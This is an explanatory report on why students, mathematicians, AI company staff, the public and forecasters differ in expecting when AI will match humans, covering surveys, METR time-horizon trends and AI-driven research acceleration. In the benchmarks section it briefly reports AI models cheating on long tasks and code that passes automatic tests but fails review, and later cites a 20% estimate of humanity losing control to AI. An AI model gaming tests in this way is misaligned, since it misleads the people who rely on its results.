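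Homework is another likely reason. Chatbots wrote passable school essays in 2023 and write passable college essays in 2026, but a student who never gave the older model a college assignment can't see the improvement. The instructor suspected that students were giving chatbots harder work at 19 than they had at 16 without realising that their standard had risen. Something similar happened when the class tried Claude Code, an AI tool that writes software. Most of the students had never programmed, so they concluded that building software was easier than they had thought and were not especially impressed that AI could do it.

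Professors had also repeatedly told students that AI was unreliable. Many students used it badly, for instance by asking for help with a course without giving the chatbot the syllabus or readings, and then blamed the model for poor answers.

All this comes from one teacher's account. Every student in the courses submitted written comments, but joining the discussions was optional. The account summarizes their views as a rough consensus, without reporting how many students held each view or what dates they gave. The teacher had also taught them about AI beforehand and graded their work, which could have influenced what they said. That influence should have led them to expect fast progress, because the teacher argued in class that AI was advancing fast, but most remained unconvinced. Another teacher at a state university, responding to the account, had not particularly noticed this attitude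 among students there, but had not noticed the opposite either.

### Expecting to lose a job to AI

Even so, at least a plurality of the politics students agreed that AI would take the jobs they hoped for before they graduated. Many thought companies would replace people with AI even if it did the work badly, because executives want fewer employees. Someone can therefore expect mass job losses within a few years and still think AI will remain mediocre for decades.

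Most other student surveys from 2025 and 2026 ask about jobs. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from The Policy Institute at King's College London, reports the largest that asks about changes by a deadline, a British survey. The polling firm Opinium questioned 1,000 university students in April 2026 and weighted the answers by age, gender and level of study. Of the students, 63% thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, compared with 56% of the general public.

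Among people who gave an opinion, about 68% of students and 70% of the public called the prediction likely. Only 7% of students answered "don't know", compared with 21% of the public. Students were more likely than the public to expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years (62% against 44%). Even so, they were more likely to call AI positive for humanity (43% against 24%).

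American students also expect AI to do them more harm than good at work. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' autumn 2025 *Harvard Youth Poll*, 45% of college students said AI would take opportunities away from them, while 16% said it would create more. A much smaller study, *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that most of its 28 respondents felt some stress about their careers because of AI. This is a generous reading, because 12 of the 23 students it counts as stressed chose 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Neither survey asked students when they thought AI would be able to do the work.

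### Early-career mathematicians

Graduate students in mathematics have had a very different experience of AI from the politics students. In May 2026, an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI announced ten more advances in mathematics and computer science in August, and in September an AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

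Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 people between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers, from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US. When asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said less likely. About 9% said more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, which leaves about a fifth who reported no change.

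Those answers give only the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. As The Algorithmic Bridge points out, the answers also describe the odds people give themselves now, not what they will end up doing.

Respondents may also be less likely to stay without believing that AI will soon outdo mathematicians. Some feared that universities would use AI as an excuse to cut funding, and others didn't want to do mathematics mainly by supervising a machine. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, an Indian news article on the survey, adds that 76.3% expected AI to make permanent academic posts harder to get, and that 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years. The second figure comes closest to a timeline, but it measures worry, and someone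 might reasonably worry about an outcome they think has only a 20% chance.

The written answers are more informative about AI's abilities. One respondent used AI to handle details and spent the time saved on choosing problems and planning the overall argument, but thought AI might overtake them at those tasks too "in the next year or so". An applied mathematician was comfortable betting that AI would not replace people who can connect different fields. Another had asked for a proof of a simple lemma, received a faulty one and called it a waste of time and money. Several said that nobody could predict what mathematics would look like in a few years. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of these answers, chosen at random from people who had agreed to be quoted, so they probably reflect the real range of views, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of respondents held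 each one.

They describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues to forward it to their departments, and it also spread through group chats, where the people most upset about AI may have been most likely to respond. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems, so the same people might have given gloomier answers a week later.

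Two months earlier, in July 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. Their mood may have been brighter because they spoke before the announcements of August and September, or because professors with permanent posts had less to fear. But job security did not reassure Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal. He said he was quite confident that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do.

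The mathematicians and the politics students were describing the same technology in the same year. Their accounts probably differ because research mathematics is near the limit of what AI can do, so each new model can visibly do something that a graduate student was doing last month, while AI has been able to write an essay on foreign policy since 2023. But the mathematicians were judging only one kind of work. A mathematician who expects AI to prove theorems better than any human by 2028 could still disagree with the much broader Harvard statement.

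## How expectations differ with use of AI, training and work in the field

The difference between the mathematicians and the politics students may mean that closer contact with AI's most advanced work leads people to expect faster progress. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest relevant comparison, between US adults and the company's staff.

### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

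Respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, regardless of whether any company would use it for them, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The staff came from every department, not just engineering. People with jobs also estimated how much of their own work AI could do by 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
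|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never match professionals (range over the eight tasks) | 19–40% | 2% or less |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |

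Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 44% of them expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That was five points higher than in the earlier survey but still 47 points below the staff. In random samples of this size, a five-point rise would be too large to be sampling error, but both samples came from an opt-in panel. News may have contributed to the rise, since an AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that same month.

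Staff and the public largely agree on what AI can do now but disagree on how fast it will improve. In the most informative figures, from TecnoAndroid's account, about a quarter of each group thought AI could already carry out a scientific study as well as a trained professional. The groups were closest on complex tasks like this one. The share who expected AI to be able to do so in 2027 was higher by about 65 percentage points among staff and 13 among the public.

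The simplest explanation for the gap would be that staff know of better models. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news article on the study, points out that they often get to try models before release.

But the question was about what is technically possible, so an unreleased model that could run a study should have counted. Staff who had used one should then have rated today's AI much higher than the public did. They rated it about the same, which suggests that access to stronger models is not the main reason for the gap.

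Staff and the public could arrive at the same percentage with different knowledge, though. The public can rate today's AI generously. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 43% thought it at least equal to professionals at scientific research. Suppose 10% of staff thought the models on sale could run a study, and another 15% had seen an unreleased model do it. The staff figure would then be 25%, partly because of inside knowledge, while the public would have reached the same figure largely by guessing. Some staff may also have taken "today" to mean the models that customers can use.

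Staff may also have inside knowledge about the rate of progress, such as how much each new model improved on the last or what the company plans to train next, without having a more capable model today. That would raise their forecasts for 2027 but not their ratings of current AI, which is the pattern in the table. Staff may also expect progress to speed up because they expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. Their median forecast, according to IT之家, was that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model.

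The groups do disagree about how much time AI saves now. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a suitable task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of staff. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. Even the public's figure is more than double the 2.2% by which the US economy grew in 2025.

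Some outsiders think the staff are too cautious. Of the staff, 58% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, but the blogger thezvi argued in *AI #191* that over 95% should have, because such a discovery was clearly more likely than not. The 95% figure refers to the share of staff who should have expected the discovery, not the probability that it would happen. If every employee had put the chance at 60%, all of them could reasonably have said that they expected it.

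### Users and non-users

Expectations also differed among the public. Of adults who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be capable of at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used AI and 96% of staff at an AI company. The 28-point gap between regular users and people who had never used AI was about 41% of the 68-point gap between people who had never used AI and the staff.

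That figure doesn't isolate the effect of using AI. Everyone who uses AI at work has a job, whereas the people who have never tried it probably include many retirees, and the two groups are likely to differ in age and education as well. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found in its August 2025 poll that attitudes and direct experience shaped opinions of AI more than demographics did. This suggests that age and education may not explain the whole difference, although the finding concerns opinions of AI rather than timelines. Not every measure of contact with AI predicts what people expect. In Sweden, self-rated knowledge of AI had almost no correlation with the dates people gave.

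"Regular use" also covers very different habits. An office worker who has AI draft an email every morning is a regular user, and so is an Anthropic employee who directs AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, although the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

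In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of people who use its Claude models, as part of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI. The researchers linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of their Claude use from mid-May to early June. They sampled up to 20 sessions per person and left out anyone with fewer than five.

Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today and in 12 months, choosing from five bands that ranged from "almost none" to "nearly all". Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for 12 months ahead than for today. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then, whereas the average US worker in the other study expected it to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030.

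People who delegated more to Claude thought AI could do more of their work, both now and in a year. The researchers measured delegation by the share of a person's sessions that were automated, meaning the user handed over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only asked for changes to the result. The same was true of people who used Claude more for work, or more often through Claude Code, its programming tool.

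More experienced workers thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks. Estimates from those with at least 15 years of experience were about 10 percentage points lower than estimates from people in their first year of work. When the researchers asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowledge of the situation. The experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

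But experienced and new workers expected about the same increase over the next 12 months, as did people in rich and poor countries and people in occupations where AI already does a lot and those where it does little. A software engineer and a construction manager, for example, started from different levels but expected roughly equal progress. By contrast, Anthropic's staff and the public agreed about the present but disagreed about the pace of progress.

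The wording probably explains part of this. Sacher and colleagues asked everyone about the same eight tasks, while the Claude users judged their own work. A new employee may spend the day on routine reports and a manager on difficult negotiations, so they could give different answers that are both right for their own jobs, even if they have identical views of AI. The 10-point difference therefore isn't good evidence that experience makes people sceptical. The bands also can't show some differences in expected progress, because a person who chooses "nearly all" for today can't choose a higher band for next year.

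People who expected AI to do more of their work were no gloomier about their own prospects. The Claude users who delegated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. At Anthropic, 95% of staff expected the company's headcount to grow within a year, even though they thought AI could do three quarters of their work by 2030. They were less hopeful about everyone else, and most expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030. Among both Anthropic staff and US workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in both groups.

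Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups don't seem to have different theories of the labour market, but have had different experiences of what AI can do. The first claim fits their data well, but different experiences are only one possible explanation for the difference between the groups.

### Why people with more exposure expect more

At least five explanations could account for these differences, and each predicts something that researchers could check.

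| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People learn from using AI | The same person expects more after starting to use AI heavily, even if an employer made the decision |
| People who already believe in AI use it more | Heavy users had high expectations before they started |
| Some jobs suit AI better | The gap shrinks among people who do similar work |
| People adopt their colleagues' opinions | New recruits move towards their team's view, even if their own use of AI stays the same |
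| People have money at stake | Employees with more shares expect faster progress than similar colleagues with fewer |

The existing data are most informative about jobs. Workers in trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least of their work. But Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do only 33% of their work by 2030, or 40% if they used it regularly. The figure was 28% for all workers and 75% for Anthropic's staff. Of the 47-point gap between all workers and Anthropic's staff, having a technical job accounts for 5 points and regular AI use for another 7, which leaves 35. The technical category is broad, including both civil engineers and programmers, so comparing the staff with people in more similar jobs might explain more of the gap.

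In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of US workers use generative AI. A survey should therefore be able to ask users and non-users who do nearly the same work when they expect AI to match humans at nearly all tasks, and compare their answers.

It is much harder to tell whether use raises expectations or expectations lead to use. Both Anthropic studies asked people about their expectations only once, so neither shows what they believed before they used AI. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that handing over whole tasks may teach people what AI can do alone, or that people who already think it capable may be more willing to hand tasks over. The same problem affects the comparison between Harvard students who had taken an AI class and those who hadn't.

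The researchers made one attempt to separate the two, using how long a person had used Claude as a rough measure of enthusiasm. Allowing for this hardly changed the link between delegation and optimism about work. The check helps only a little, because many people sign up early out of curiosity or because their employer tells them to. It also concerned optimism about pay and jobs, not expectations of how much AI would be able to do.

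The politics students used chatbots constantly but noticed little progress, which is evidence against a simple version of the learning explanation. Learning also doesn't have to raise expectations. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares US businesses' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than they predicted, then briefly faster, and lately close to their predictions. If experience made the predictions more accurate, it corrected them both downward and upward.

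Gender could also contribute to the link between delegation and expectations. Women made up 12% of the Claude users in the survey, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after the researchers adjusted for occupation. At Harvard, men were more likely than women to expect AI to surpass humans. If the same is true of Claude users, some of the apparent effect of delegation may reflect a difference between men and women.

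Among Anthropic's staff, the remaining explanations are hard to tell apart because they apply to the same people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Someone who joined for that reason presumably already expected very powerful AI. They then worked among colleagues who thought the same, and received shares in the company.

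Colleagues can't have fully conformed to one another's views, because the staff split 58% to 42% on whether a Nobel-level discovery would be possible by 2027. But almost none of them said "never" to any task, which could be due to recruitment as easily as to conversation at work. Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff would help separate these explanations. If colleagues change minds, people who joined for reasons other than their views on AI should move towards the majority view after they arrive.

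Anthropic's staff have a financial motive to expect a lot from AI. Their pay includes equity awards, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become*, and the company listed on the stock market on 19 November, about three months after the staff poll. High expectations of AI help to support the share price. This motive can affect even sincere answers, since it is easy to believe in something that would make you rich.

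However, some staff expectations would be unusual in advertising. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at the company, forecast in November that AI would match or exceed top human experts in nearly every field by around the end of 2027. Lin also saw a 20% chance of humanity losing meaningful control to advanced AI, and urged companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. Someone motivated only by the share price would be unlikely to urge a slowdown. But calling a product dangerously powerful also implies that it is powerful, so gloomy forecasts don't rule out a financial influence.

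The gap also appears outside Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and a separate group of AI experts, found that the two groups differed widely in both enthusiasm and predictions. One company's shares or culture are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Money and the influence of colleagues remain possible explanations, because many experts elsewhere also earn their living from AI and work with others who do.

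Anthropic studied its own staff and customers, and it sells the product they were judging. Employees knew that their employer was asking, which may have discouraged some from doubting the company's prospects. The customer survey left out people who gave up on Claude because it disappointed them, as well as those who use it only occasionally. If disappointment both lowers expectations and makes people stop using Claude, a survey of the remaining users will overstate how much using AI raises expectations.

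As with the Harvard classes, these explanations would be easier to separate with repeated surveys of the same people or with random assignment, which researchers have already used to study judgements of AI. Sacher and colleagues could also learn a good deal by comparing Anthropic staff by joining date and shareholding.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the study, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If that is right, and if staff formed their expectations mainly by using AI, by early 2028 the public should expect about as much of AI over the following few years as staff did in August 2026. If recruitment, the influence of colleagues or owning shares matters more, a large gap should remain even among people who by then use AI as heavily as Anthropic's staff do now.

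## The reasons people give for early and late dates

The fullest record of why people expect early or late dates comes from LEAP, whose panellists explain their forecasts in writing. In its first wave, in 2025, they estimated which of three scenarios the panel would choose to describe AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles about half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best humans in most fields. Murphy and colleagues grouped the explanations by argument and printed examples from each side.

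The examples come from experts and superforecasters. They illustrate the arguments but don't show how many people held each one. The question was also easy to misread because it asked what share of panellists would pick each scenario, not how likely each scenario was, as titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. This affects the percentages more than the reasons, since the printed explanations are nearly all about AI rather than how colleagues would vote.

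### Extending a steady trend

Many panellists who expected rapid progress argued from past trends. AI's measured abilities have grown at a steady exponential rate for years, and these panellists saw no sign of this stopping, so they expected AI to take on very long projects within a few years. Some cited METR's time horizons.

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR runs each AI model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, explains that this measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.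 Models usually finish several times faster than people.

In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The horizon would have to double about 1.4 times to reach 8 hours, a full working day (log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4). If each doubling takes 4 to 7 months, that would take roughly 5 to 10 months, which puts the date between October 2026 and March 2027.

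METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months, but recent models have improved faster. By October 2026, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, the trend reaches 8 hours in early November 2026. The two ends of the interval give dates of late September and mid-December.

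It is hard to check whether this happened, because as of October METR had no 80% figures for newer frontier models, and its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But a model's horizon can be roughly predicted from its score on a general index of AI ability. With this method, figures in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* imply an 80% horizon of around nine hours for late 2026, which fits the trend.

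Individual measurements are very noisy. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate, so one model above the trend line is weak evidence of acceleration. Models also sometimes cheat. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

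Progress could also slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be. One LEAP panellist thought AI was already approaching the flat part of the curve. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. It still describes the current rate as suggestive of AGI in about three years.

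It is also unclear what is growing exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale measures AI ability in equal steps, the way a thermometer measures temperature in degrees. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is one doubling, and so is going from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks, but nobody has shown that the two are equally large gains in ability.

### From software tasks to nearly all tasks

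People who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Reaching 8 hours on software tasks would not establish that, and still less would it establish HLMI. To get from the trend to nearly all human work, one also has to accept that:

1. The doubling continues. Growing from 3.1 hours to 2,000, about one working year, takes 9.3 doublings. The trend gets there in 2029 at 129 days per doubling, or in 2031 at seven months.
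2. Other kinds of work follow. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon 1,000 times shorter is ten doublings behind, which adds between 3.5 and 6 years.
3. Success on tidy test tasks carries over to ordinary work.
4. An 80% success rate is good enough, or higher reliability soon follows.
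5. Machines can also do the physical work, and do all of it more cheaply than people.

The first two assumptions alone move the date for year-long tasks in the slower field to 2033–2037. That is still earlier than many people expect, so most of the disagreement is about the other three assumptions.

Depending on these further assumptions, people can draw different conclusions from the same trend. Two LEAP panellists both expected the METR trend to lead to AI that could do weeks or months of work by around 2030. One saw this as a reason to expect the rapid scenario, while the other thought it "mostly seems like the moderate progress world".

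In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the best-known version of the chart requires only 50% success and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects higher success rates to follow the same trend. That is plausible, but METR hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

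### Benchmarks and everyday work

The assumption about tidy tasks has the most evidence against it. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and to have results that a computer can check, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. As Lee notes, real tasks often depend on other tasks and people, their goals may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

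METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that the code an AI agent wrote for a small set of real software tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A benchmark that scores only the tests would count much of that code as a success.

Naam compared the benchmark trend with data on AI performance inside Google and OpenAI. After an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths predicted from the general index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

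A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would only delay the early dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 21 months at the recent rate. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, doublings on the benchmark will become less and less useful for judging progress on ordinary work.

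But other figures from the same company show rapid progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also gave agents more complex work during the year, which could hide some of the improvement. AI in real work seems to fail at many short tasks while completing many long ones, so how capable it looks depends greatly on whether the threshold for success is 80% or 50%.

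### Computing power, energy and money

Another argument for early dates is that larger models trained with more data and computing power have been more capable, and companies keep buying more computing power, so AI should keep improving. LEAP panellists who expected rapid progress often made this argument, and some added that competition between companies and between countries would sustain investment.

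Revenue helps pay for this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

Panellists who expected slow progress predicted shortages of training data, affordable chips or, most often, electricity. One expected energy to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". In a later wave, some forecasters described the data-centre boom as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies raise revenue without hiring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

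Revenue can't keep growing eightfold a year for long, since three more years at that rate would multiply it by 512. But slower growth in spending would probably lengthen the doubling time for the software tasks AI can complete, not stop progress. If that doubling time went from 129 days back to seven months, AI would reach year-long tasks about two years later. A shortage is therefore a much better reason for a forecast in the 2030s or 2040s than for "never".

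### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes the pace stays the same, but AI might increase it. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, this process produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate.

When LEAP's panellists made this argument in 2025, it was mostly speculation, but there is now some evidence for it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be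 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

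Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Infobae adds that the index METR relied on covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

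Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Large gains for individuals are also compatible with a modest gain for the company. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). With half the work done 12 times as fast, this is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8. If AI could do only half the work, the overall speed-up could not exceed 2, however fast the AI was.

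LEAP panellists who expected slow progress made the same point with shipping, arguing that if world trade grew enormously, a delay in the Suez Canal would cost much more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges that the speed-up could be limited by tasks AI can't easily do or by a lack of computing power. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

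People who expect early dates reply that the share of work AI can do is rising. If AI can do 50% of the work, the whole job can be sped up by at most a factor of 2, but at 90% the limit is a factor of 10. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

New ideas may be the hardest part to automate. In another METR test, six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The project's maintainer thought most of the AI's ideas were usable but many were not very original.

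### How people can agree on benchmarks and differ by decades

The forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil both accept that AI is improving quickly on benchmarks. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, first estimates when AI will reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks. He then lists the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling very large programs or working without an automatic score, and estimates how long each will take to close. Using this method, he estimated that AI would outperform the best programmers in a few years.

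In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Erdil doubts that current trends lead to the automation of everything within two or three years, and expects AI agents to struggle with abilities that are easy for people but hard for machines. Dwarkesh says in *AGI is still 30 years away* that Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is implausible.

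That last doubt can change a forecast by many years. Suppose both agree on when AI will reach top benchmark scores, and that closing the remaining gaps would take 20 years at today's pace of research. If AI instead doubles the pace every year, researchers make 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years' worth of progress in the first four years and finish a few months later. Measuring how fast research is accelerating might settle this disagreement, but better benchmark scores would not.

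The disagreement goes back at least to the dialogue *AI Timelines*, in which three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question estimated when 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Erdil, the most cautious of the three, later moved to a much earlier date, estimating 20 years even though the milestone was slightly harder.

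### What insiders expect

Some people expect human-level AI soon because the people building it do. Several heads of AI companies give very early dates. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

Several LEAP panellists were unimpressed by company heads' predictions. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud", and another recalled Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company heads have every reason to give early dates, and that nobody relies on cryptocurrency executives to predict the future of cryptocurrency.

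A forecaster's motive to exaggerate is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Some of the panellists who thought AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that one of them, Navier–Stokes, was close to being solved. One sceptic cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. An AI produced a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026.

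People close to the work don't agree with one another, either. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of economists, policy specialists or academic computer scientists. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil had some of the latest dates and his colleague Matthew Barnett some of the earliest, as they discuss in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*.

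### Physical work, unrecorded knowledge and missing ideas

LEAP's panellists agreed more about robotics than about any other limitation. A roboticist doubted that physical abilities would improve quickly "regardless of how good the brain is", because of problems such as unreliable sensors and communication delays. Another panellist pointed out that self-driving cars had taken more than 15 years and over $100 billion, and that companies were still expanding the service.

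The same example can support an earlier date. Panellists who expected many driverless taxis noted that Waymo, the largest American operator, was more than doubling every year, and that technologies often improve quickly once people use them. Slow progress in robotics would delay HLMI and full automation of labour, but would hardly affect the date for AGI as LEAP defines it, which covers non-physical work. One panellist expected rapid progress in most fields and only moderate progress in robotics.

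Office jobs are also hard to automate because much of what an experienced worker knows isn't written down. One LEAP panellist, adapting an old saying, said that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. Sceptics have made a similar argument before. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that automation would depend on how well programmers could plan for every contingency, but Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out that later AI learned from examples instead.

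That reply works for skills people can demonstrate but can't explain, such as writing a tactful letter. It works less well for facts nobody has recorded, such as why a client left in 2019 or which manager must approve a purchase. An AI system would have to learn these as a new employee does, by asking or by being present long enough to find out. This could slow adoption by years, but it isn't an obvious reason to think AI will never match people.

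Other panellists thought that today's methods would never be enough, and that the moderate and rapid scenarios both required a "massive paradigm shift". They considered early dates unjustified because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. But that also means it could happen early. One expert drew the more defensible conclusion and gave wide ranges because of this unpredictability.

### Human qualities and the reasons lay people give

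One of the better-documented reasons outside expert circles is the belief that machines can never have certain human qualities. The Claude users who thought AI would never match human judgement or build trust gave this kind of reason. Americans' low expectations of AI as a judge or moral adviser may come from the same belief, though YouGov didn't ask why.

These answers may mix beliefs about what AI can do with preferences about what it should do. Someone may think AI will always give worse moral advice than a wise person, or may not want a machine to decide who goes to prison. Better AI could prove the belief wrong without changing the preference. One LEAP panellist was torn between thinking AI is overhyped and suspecting that people who see intelligence as uniquely human are like those who once placed the Earth at the centre of the universe.

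Lay people also judge from their own experience, so the politics students and the young mathematicians formed very different impressions of how fast AI was improving.

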